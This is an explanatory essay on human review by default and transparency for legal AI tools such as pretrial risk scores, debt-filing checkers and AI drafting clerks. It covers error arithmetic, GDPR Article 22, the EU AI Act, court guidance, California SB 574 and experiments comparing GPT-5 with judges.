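# Human review by default and transparency in high-stakes legal AI

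## Legal decision tools, human review and the terms used to judge them

A legal decision tool is software whose output informs a decision about someone's legal rights, duties or liberty. Some of these tools estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Others check court filings for missing evidence. Judges' staff have also begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for research and drafting. Human review means that a person examines the output. Review by default means that this happens unless someone with authority switches it off and records why. Transparency means that people can see how a tool works, or at least learn that a court used one.

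Neither human review nor transparency guarantees fewer wrong decisions. A reviewer can miss the software's mistakes and can also replace a correct output with a wrong one, so the value of review depends on how often each happens and on how accurate the tool is.

### Three tools and their errors

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that American judges consult when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *How the PSA Works*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists its nine factors, which include age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and earlier missed court dates. Each factor's points vary by the outcome being predicted. The PSA converts the totals for missing court and for a new arrest into separate scores from 1 to 6, and a third total determines whether it flags the defendant for risk of a new violent arrest. A locally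 written table matches the scores to release conditions, and the judge makes the release decision.

A score like this is a probability, so no single case can prove it wrong. A defendant with a 20% chance of missing court will sometimes miss it. To count errors, someone has to choose a cut-off above which the score is treated as a prediction that the person won't appear. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat this choice as normative, because a lower cut-off catches more of the people who abscond but also labels more harmless people as risky.

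Filing checkers, a different kind of tool, assess whether a case file meets legal requirements. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 debt cases a year in which a creditor has asked for a default judgment, a ruling the creditor can win when the debtor never responds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Default Assistant, a program that reads such a file and marks seven legal requirements as satisfied or not. To satisfy one of them, the complaint must give the date of the last payment, a sworn declaration must support that date, and the creditor must have sued within four years of it. The program errs when its mark differs from the one a careful reader of the same file would give.

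Trained law students who marked 188 files independently mostly agreed, with agreement ranging from 88% to 100% depending on the requirement. These figures overstate their consistency, because nearly all the files pass and two people who tick "satisfied" almost every time will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where the students found any failures. On whether the evidence supported the balance owed, agreement was 92% but kappa was only 0.50. Worledge and colleagues therefore took the majority of three readers as the correct answer, which is reasonable but means that the standard for correctness is itself the judgment of at least two of three trained students.

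The third kind of tool drafts and summarizes text. The company Learned Hand sells courts an "AI clerk" built from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google language models. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), attorneys at the Riverside County court mainly use it to draft research memos for judges. Accounts of the parallel pilot in Los Angeles conflict. The court's executive officer told CalMatters that six judges and their attorneys use the tool to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings, while a court spokesperson said that testing covers only motions the court has already decided. In the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI* (2026), Lawrence Riff, the judge who supervises the civil division, denied that judges are using generative AI to draft orders.

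Two federal court orders from the summer of 2025 show the kinds of errors AI can introduce in drafting. A law clerk in Mississippi had used the AI tool Perplexity, and an intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reported that the New Jersey opinion also misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. A citation, quotation or fact that a language model has made up is called a hallucination.

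These tools differ in how confidently anyone can call their outputs wrong. A clerk can check for a missed court date in the court's own records, since APPR counts a failure to appear only if the person missed a pretrial hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar. New arrests are a worse measure because they depend on where the police spend their time and because many crimes go unreported, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use missed appearances. But a defendant held in jail cannot miss a hearing, so nobody learns whether the prediction about that person was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it makes the error rate of a risk score partly a guess.

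Only part of a legal opinion can be checked by looking it up. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but deciding whether it supports the proposition requires interpretation, and competent judges may disagree indefinitely about whether the ruling is right. Henry Wingate, the Mississippi judge, made a similar distinction in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, attributing the mistakes to a failure to confirm the accuracy of information rather than to errors in core legal reasoning (Wingate, 2025). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the legal correctness of an opinion as an example of an outcome that is intrinsically hard to measure. A published error rate for a drafting tool will therefore tend to include fake citations but omit bad arguments.

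### Who has to act before the decision takes effect

A human in the loop must act on each case before the decision takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors decisions that take effect unless that person steps in. The National Center for State Courts, in *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025), distinguishes the two by how closely the person is engaged. The person in the loop checks facts, revises and makes the final decision, while the person on the loop provides general supervision. Runyon (2025), in *Generative AI in legal*, gives a courthouse example of each. A law clerk who researches case law with AI and checks that the references are sound is in the loop, while a clerk who spot-checks a robotic process as it copies data into the case management system is on the loop.

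Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if the person does nothing, and small design choices can settle this without anyone noticing. Worledge and colleagues gave participants ten minutes per case, after which the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This default is harmless in a study, but in a courthouse it would turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop whenever the reviewer ran out of time.

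When review is optional, each user decides whether to check. The Los Angeles pilot has a stricter rule, at least on paper. Court officials say judges must review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The Mississippi order shows how customary review can fall short of review by default. Wingate's chambers normally put every draft opinion through several levels of checking, including cite-checking software, but an early draft went onto the public docket without any of it. Nobody with authority had decided to skip the review, and apparently nothing in the process stopped a clerk from posting an unreviewed file. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently and a printout of each cited case to be attached to the final version.

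### Measuring the tool

A positive is whatever the tool looks for, which is a predicted missed hearing or arrest for the PSA and a defect for the filing checker. A false positive is a mistaken flag and a false negative is a miss, but who is harmed by each depends on the tool. A false positive from a risk score may lead to a defendant losing some liberty. In a debt case, a false positive delays the creditor, while a false negative hurts the person being sued, who ends up with a judgment that the evidence did not support.

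Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. In the Los Angeles experiment, students working without the software completed 204 case reviews, 32 of which involved a defect in the last payment date or the time limit that runs from it. The students caught about 29 of the 32, a recall of 91%, which looks excellent on its own. But their precision was 41%, because they also rejected about 40 filings that met the requirement.

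Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even less informative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Such a model has a recall of zero. For scores, researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no cut-off. AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who missed court above a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 in a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Calibration is a separate property, which validation studies seldom report. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to do what was predicted.

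### Measuring the reviewer

All of these figures describe a tool or a person working alone. When a person reviews the tool's outputs, two rates measure how they respond. The catch rate is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who divide the resulting mistakes into two types. The study describes an omission error as overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it, and a commission error as following a wrong instruction. A reviewer who looks only at the requirements flagged by a filing checker can catch every false alarm but will not find a defect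 that the software missed.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's output even when it is better than their own judgment. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose title states that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), whether people show aversion or appreciation depends on the context.

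*What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment that compared the US Military Academy with the general public, classified following incorrect advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. Automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and algorithm aversion was 45.1% and 44.4%. The counts behind these percentages share a single denominator, so each percentage depends on how often the advice was right as well as how people reacted, and shouldn't be used as a miss rate or a false override rate. Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour. A judge who departs from a correct risk score may distrust software, may have seen something in the courtroom that the score leaves out, or may be weighing punishment as well as risk.

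### Four things called transparency

A model is readable if a person can follow its whole calculation and repeat it by hand. The PSA qualifies because APPR publishes the points for every factor, although APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, does not qualify because its owner, Equivant, releases little documentation. The model itself may be simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a simple weighted sum. People call a model opaque when it is secret or when it is too complicated to follow, but disclosure fixes only secrecy.

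Disclosing a tool's code and data lets outsiders such as auditors rerun it, feed in test cases and count the mistakes, but it does not make the tool understandable. For example, a court could publish the billions of numbers inside a language model, and judges still could not tell why it had produced a particular sentence.

A reviewer working on a case can use the reasons for that particular output. APPR requires each pretrial report to show the person's result on all nine factors along with the three scores, which is enough for the reviewer to recalculate the scores. The Default Assistant instead quotes the line in the filing that supports its answer and links to the page. The reviewer can check the quotation, but it does not show how the language model arrived at its answer.

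Transparency also includes telling people that a tool was used. NCSC wants relevant information to reach the people who receive a tool's output as well as its licensed users. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require much less. CalMatters found that their policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written a document entirely, and neither court would say whether litigants know about the tests. If the Los Angeles rule on editing means that a judge must edit every draft, then arguably no ruling there is ever written entirely by AI, and a judge who follows the rule never has to disclose that AI was used.

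### When review lowers the error rate

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false override rate. Wrong outputs make up a share *e* of all cases, and the reviewers leave a fraction 1 − *c* of them standing. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and the reviewers spoil a fraction *f* of those. So:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs. These are illustrative values. Over 1,000 cases:

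| Tool error rate | Errors with no review | Tool errors left standing | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 24 |

The same reviewers remove 11 errors in the middle row but add about 14 in the bottom row. This is because the better tool leaves them fewer mistakes to find and a slightly larger number of correct outputs that they could make wrong, not because they have become worse at reviewing.

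Review helps when the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber those it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*, which means *e* must exceed *f*/(*c* + *f*). For these reviewers the break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. At a 1% error rate, catching more errors would not be enough, because reviewers who caught all ten would still make about 20 correct outputs wrong. With the catch rate at 60%, the false override rate would have to fall below roughly 0.6% for review to help at that error rate.

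The formula assumes each case has two possible outcomes, so changing a wrong answer always produces the right one. That fits a requirement that a filing either meets or fails, but it fits a draft ruling poorly, because a reviewer can notice a bad paragraph and replace it with another bad one. For tools that draft rulings, *c* has to mean errors corrected, which will be fewer than errors noticed.

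It also assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the tool improves, which may not hold. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency among doctors, who are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over. If the reviewers above became complacent about a reliable tool and caught only 30% of its errors, the break-even point would rise to about 6.3%, and reviewing the 5% tool would increase the errors from 50 to 54. Growing trust could also make reviewers less inclined to override correct outputs. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *f* to *c*, so it would not move if both rates halved.

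Finally, the arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which few courts would accept. At a 1% error rate, the original reviewers correct 6 mistakes and introduce about 20. Review would still be worthwhile if the average mistake it corrected did more than 3.3 times as much harm as the average mistake it introduced. That might be the case where the tool's errors put people in jail and the reviewers' errors mostly cause delays.

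## Deciding which legal decisions a person must review

Courts and agencies have four reasons to have a person review a tool's output before acting on it. The reviewer may catch the tool's errors. The reviewer may know facts that are missing from the tool's data, for example that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. Somebody has to answer for the decision. And people who stand to lose their liberty or their home may deserve a hearing before another human.

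Evidence about accuracy can defeat the first two reasons for human review, which are catching errors and adding facts. If reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they repair, review adds more errors than it removes, and extra facts don't help a reviewer who weighs them badly. Accountability and the defendant's hearing remain reasons for review even when it doesn't improve accuracy. An appeal court can question the reasoning of the judge who signed a sentence, whatever the software would have chosen, and a defendant can put an argument to that judge and get an answer. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that a person in such a system might play, and they warn policymakers against adding a person without deciding which role that person should fill.

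The reviewer still needs enough time and authority to serve the last two purposes. A clerk with ninety seconds per file and no power to change the result can't give anyone a hearing, even if the clerk signs the decision. People also want different things from a hearing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies in which people thought algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. But *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) summarizes a 2025 study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which Black participants rated courts' legitimacy and fairness notably higher than white and Hispanic participants did when AI was involved in a decision, perhaps because they saw AI as a check on biased judges.

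### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known default is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. A law that authorizes automation must include its own suitable safeguards. A separate directive puts similar limits on police and other criminal law enforcement bodies.

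The reach of the restriction depends largely on the word "solely". Green points out that in criminal justice and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision, so the restriction does not cover many of the tools that cause the most public anger. An agency that does automate its decisions can try to avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". In response, the EU's data protection authorities said in guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

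In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because only SCHUFA could explain the score, and it would not have counted as having made a decision.

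The ruling concerned credit, but its logic would also cover a fraud score that officers handling benefits claims almost always follow. Whether the score's supplier is making decisions would then depend on how its customers behave. Under some of the guidance that Green reviews, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Yet reviewers of a tool that is wrong in 1% of cases ought to agree with it about 99% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether reviewers are checking the tool's output carefully or simply approving it. An auditor would need to know whether they disagree more often when the tool is wrong.

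The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The same Act also reverses the default for most decisions. An organization may automate them if it tells the people affected, lets them make representations, and provides human intervention and a way to contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, a British claimant may have to ask for the reviewer whom EU law would normally require from the start. As Green argues of such rights, people must request the review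 after the decision has harmed them, many lack the knowledge or money to do so, and the remedy may be slow.

### The EU AI Act and its delayed duties

While Article 22 regulates decisions, the EU's AI Act mostly regulates the tools. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

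None of this requires a person to act on every case. A court could arguably satisfy Article 14 with a human on the loop, although the Act's preamble states that final decision-making in courts must remain a human activity.

The Act also exempts some tools from the high-risk category, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The preamble's examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and translating files. The provider decides whether its tool qualifies and must document that decision. Tools that profile individuals are never exempt.

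Preparing a judge for a ruling is hard to separate from influencing it. A summary of a motion helps the judge prepare, but if it leaves out the losing side's best argument, it may determine the ruling. The exemption is supposed to cover only tools that don't materially influence the outcome, and a vendor can't know whether its tool qualifies without studying how judges use its summaries.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In July an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the listed uses, including those in courts, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A European court buying a tool today can write Article 14's requirements into the contract, but the Act does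 not yet impose them.

### What courts require of their own judges

The judiciary of England and Wales has a simpler rule. In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* committed it to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reported that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use in advance. The pilots have started with lower-risk tasks such as transcription, redaction and building chronologies, and they measure how much human checking each one needs.

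In February 2025, the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, a US group run by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute, published guidance that sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers. *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) assigns a human on the loop to minimal-risk uses, such as summarizing meetings, and a human in the loop to moderate-risk and high-risk uses. The fourth tier, unacceptable risk, covers systems that automate decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health and housing.

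Between February and August, the consortium moved opinion drafting from moderate risk, the tier that included legal research, to high risk. By August, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) listed drafting a substantive opinion as high risk because it directly affects precedent and individual rights. Both tiers require a human in the loop. For a moderate risk, the reviewer verifies citations and checks that the output is accurate, whereas for a high risk, the reviewer must exercise legal judgment and take responsibility for the final decision. An NCSC web summary and a table from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still put draft opinions in the moderate tier. A court that copies either could end up checking whether the cases in a draft exist without asking whether they support the ruling.

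The top tier can be hard to apply. The August guidance rules out automated decisions on incarceration "even if humans are in the loop", but a tool that predicts reoffending for a sentencing judge is only high risk. The distinction seems to be whether the output is the decision or an input to it, and SCHUFA shows that an input becomes a decision when people always follow it. The guidance also treats any use as unacceptable if even a first draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Read literally, this might rule out most draft opinions, because a draft has to influence the judge to save any work.

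Some judges set their own limits on AI use. The R Street Institute describes two federal judges, Allison Goddard and Xavier Rodriguez, who use AI to search case records, summarize testimony and prepare questions for hearings but won't use it for matters such as bail or custody. Brazil has gone further than the American guidance on one point. Ferrari and colleagues report that its national rules for courts prohibit predicting reoffending from personality traits and require safeguards for other uses classified as high-risk.

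California's SB 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, places the lightest duties on judges. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify its outputs and must tell the court when they have used it for a document they submit. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation in a filing. An earlier draft said "read and verified", and the removal of "read" matters because a lawyer can verify that a case exists without reading it. Arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI.

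The law contains no such ban for judges. It orders the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit Standard 10.80. The Judicial Council of California (2025) considered that standard in July 2025 together with a companion rule, 10.430. The rule is binding but doesn't cover judges' adjudicative work. The standard does, but California's standards of judicial administration are recommendations. Legislators considered stronger requirements. When an Assembly committee approved the bill in June, Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026) described it as imposing safeguards on judges as well. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that, before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement that judicial officers disclose whether anyone had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The law as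 signed therefore doesn't match the R Street Institute's description of the bill as barring judges from delegating decisions to AI.

The same think tank argues that mandatory review of AI-assisted filings is redundant because professional rules already require lawyers to submit accurate citations. The argument is fair for lawyers, because opponents check their work and judges can sanction them. It is weaker for judges, who the think tank itself says face few formal consequences for AI errors.

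### Who may switch the review off

The policies above mostly do not specify who may switch off review or what record that person must leave. The English statement, as reported, has no provision for switching off review of material used in judicial work. Article 22 allows review to be switched off by legislation, by contract or with the consent of the person affected, but not by an overworked official.

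Many existing procedures require staff to justify disagreeing with a tool when they should require staff to justify agreeing with it. Green notes that the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its screening tool. Staff who agree with the tool need neither. This makes acceptance the default, though there may be good reasons to discourage careless overrides.

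A court could give the power to switch off human review to its presiding judge or to a body like the English steering group. The vendor shouldn't hold that power, and neither should the reviewer whose backlog would shrink. The best reason to switch review off is evidence from that court's own cases that reviewers cause more harm than they prevent. Even then, the decision should cover only a defined class of cases, and the affected person should still be able to get a human review quickly.

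Backlog is a more difficult ground for skipping human review. The R Street Institute reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year, and that delay lengthens pretrial detention. Slow review can therefore keep in jail the people it is meant to protect. One compromise is to let favourable outcomes take effect without review and have a person review adverse ones first. A recommendation to release a defendant could take effect immediately, while a recommendation to detain would wait for a judge. This works less well for debt cases like those in Los Angeles, where the adverse outcome is an approved filing. Nearly all filings are approved, so reviewing only the approvals would save almost no work.

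When a court switches off human review, it should record who made that decision, which cases it covers, what evidence supports it and when it expires. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts already asks courts to keep detailed records of the tasks for which they use AI, so this adds a few fields. The decision should expire because a vendor can update the model, and the evidence would then be about a version the court no longer uses. The court should also note in each affected case file that no person reviewed the decision, because people who don't know this can't ask for human review.

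### Sorting six tasks

The table applies these rules to six tasks. NCSC does not classify debt-file checks. The AI Act column is an interpretation of the Act's text that no court has yet ruled on.

| Task | NCSC tier | EU AI Act, once its duties start | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a hearing | Minimal | Not high-risk | Staff monitor and can intervene |
| Transcribing a hearing | Moderate | Probably exempt | A person checks the passages anyone relies on |
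| Researching case law | Moderate | High-risk unless only preparatory | A person opens and reads each cited case |
| Checking a debt file before judgment | Unlisted, closest to high | High-risk | A person checks every approval against the file |
| Drafting an opinion | High | High-risk | The judge tests the reasoning as well as the citations |
| Scoring a defendant for sentencing | High | High-risk, or banned if it rests solely on profiling | The judge decides and gives reasons beyond the score |

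The consequence of a task matters more than how difficult it looks. In the debt file, the date of the last payment goes straight into a ruling on what someone owes, even though finding it looks like clerical work and NCSC puts help with routine procedural filings in the moderate tier. Automating the sentence itself would move a sentencing task into the unacceptable tier.

A task can also change risk tiers even if the software stays the same. Thomson Reuters gives the example of scheduling, which is usually minimal risk but can become high risk. If the calendar determines how long people wait in jail for a bail hearing, a scheduling error keeps them there days longer. A court should therefore classify each use of a tool separately, including any new uses that staff find later.

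### Green's objection to oversight rules

All of these rules assume that a reviewer can do the job. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasized human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, though they suggested three components: the reviewer can disagree with the tool, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of depending on the tool.

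Green argues that the evidence is against relying on override powers, explanations or training to make human review work. People who are free to override algorithms tend to override the wrong outputs, explanations can increase trust in bad recommendations, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the tool's predictions, which is harder than making their own.

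The second half of the objection is that, however accurate reviewers are, a promise of human oversight makes a weak tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame when it fails. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, accepted the COMPAS risk score at sentencing partly because judges keep their discretion. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief told a television interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Austria's employment service did something similar in advance, praising its algorithm for objectivity and precision but calling it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

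Accountability is a weak reason to require human review when the person who answers for the decision had no say over the tool, the time allowed or the caseload. The arrangement then mainly protects the people who decided those things.

Green's alternative puts the burden on the institution, in two stages. The agency first has to justify the tool in writing. Some uses are off limits however accurate the tool is, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is for that purpose:

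| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | Mainly or entirely the algorithm | Mainly or entirely people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy tool** | Mainly or entirely people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |

If people will work with the tool, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, then testing the tool with the practitioners who will use it, and monitoring it after launch. In the second stage of the proposal, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the tool until the public or an elected body approves. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar requirement for surveillance technology, which city departments can use only after the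 city council has considered a public report and voted.

Under this scheme, the debt-file check would be a candidate for near-automation if testing showed it to be reliable, because deciding whether a creditor sued within four years requires little discretion. The NCSC tiers sort decisions by stakes, which weighs in favor of human review. The two approaches agree about sentencing and draft opinions but conflict on high-stakes decisions under a clear rule. In those cases, the choice depends on which purpose of review the court cares about. Someone who wants fewer wrong judgments should follow the test results, but those results can't show whether a debtor deserves a human decision before losing $5,000.

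One of several replies to Green is that accuracy was never the only purpose of human review. Crootof, Kaminski and Price share the worry about adding humans carelessly, but conclude that lawmakers should choose a role for the person and regulate the whole system of person and machine. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes treating them as democracies treat officeholders, with duties to give reasons, limited terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. Both proposals keep the human reviewer and add institutional controls, which is compatible with much of Green's scheme.

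Human review may also work better than Green's headline suggests. Green says that how much improved design could achieve is an open empirical question, and cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. An evaluation of the Allegheny tool found that staff overrode many of its errors. The 2022 article draws mostly on predictions and classifications, such as risk scores and face matches, which are hard to check on the spot. The older results may not apply to tools that let a reviewer click through to the sentence they quote, since a quotation is easier to check.

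Green would leave decisions to people until there is evidence for a tool, but people make errors too. An agency that spends two years gathering that evidence may make worse decisions in the meantime than it would have made with the tool. Public approval doesn't ensure that a tool is good either, since a council can vote for a bad one because it sounds tough on crime. Even so, Green's demand for evidence before adoption seems right for high-stakes tools, and a court shouldn't cite human reviewers as the safeguard if it can't show that they catch errors.

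### When the tool follows the law more often than the judge

The opposite objection is that the reviewer may be the weak point. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges. In the experiment, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The only question is whether to apply Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which doesn't cap them.

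The experimenters created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the location of the accident, and which party was more sympathetic. The court was either in Wyoming, where judges follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, where they follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Under the looser standard, the experimenters treated the state where both parties lived as the correct answer. The accident happened in one of the two states and both parties lived in the other, and either the injured woman or the driver was made more sympathetic. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges reached it 52% of the time.

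Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree, but the judges did seem to dislike the cap. Only 31% applied it, although 46% should have under the experimenters' reading of the law. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation.

They also doubt that every departure was an error. South Dakota's standard lists several contacts to weigh, and the court materials allow exceptions to the law of the shared home. One judge made a reasonable argument for Kansas law because the car came from a rental company there and the plaintiff was treated there. Wyoming's rule leaves little to argue about, so that half of the experiment avoids this problem. Judges followed the law about 77% of the time in the Wyoming half, weighting its four versions equally, compared with 45% in the South Dakota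 half. The ambiguity of South Dakota's standard therefore explains a good part of the gap between the judges and GPT-5, but not all of it. Each version had only about eight judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so their error rate in real cases could be much lower.

The perfect score also needs care. Two hundred runs of one model are closer to asking one judge the same question repeatedly than to polling 200 judges, and all of them concerned a single legal issue. Results for other models varied widely:

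| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1's 50% result is the most useful one here for a buyer. The model always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived, so a court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

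Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-5's record makes it a better judge. They had found a similar pattern with an older model, GPT-4o, which decided a simulated war crimes appeal in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026). GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment. The 31 federal judges in the experiment gave precedent less weight and were more lenient to the sympathetic defendant. Most people would not prefer the students as judges. Legal realists, who hold that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, can read the judges' departures as the way law adapts to cases its drafters did not foresee. On that view, a tool that never departs from the rules would leave the law's mistakes in place. A defender of formal rules would answer that a legislature chose the cap, and that a judge who quietly avoids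 it has taken a power that voters didn't grant.

The results don't show what would happen if judges reviewed GPT-5's answers. Klerman and Spamann's judges worked alone and never saw a recommendation, so their 48% departure rate doesn't measure how often judges would wrongly override the model. Some might have changed their view of the cap after reading the model's reasoning. But the experiment does weaken the assumption that review by a judge makes applying a clear rule more accurate. For such questions, a court may need to justify review by accountability and the right to a hearing. Posner and Saran raise a version of the accountability point, doubting that voters would accept a machine judge they couldn't influence through appointments.

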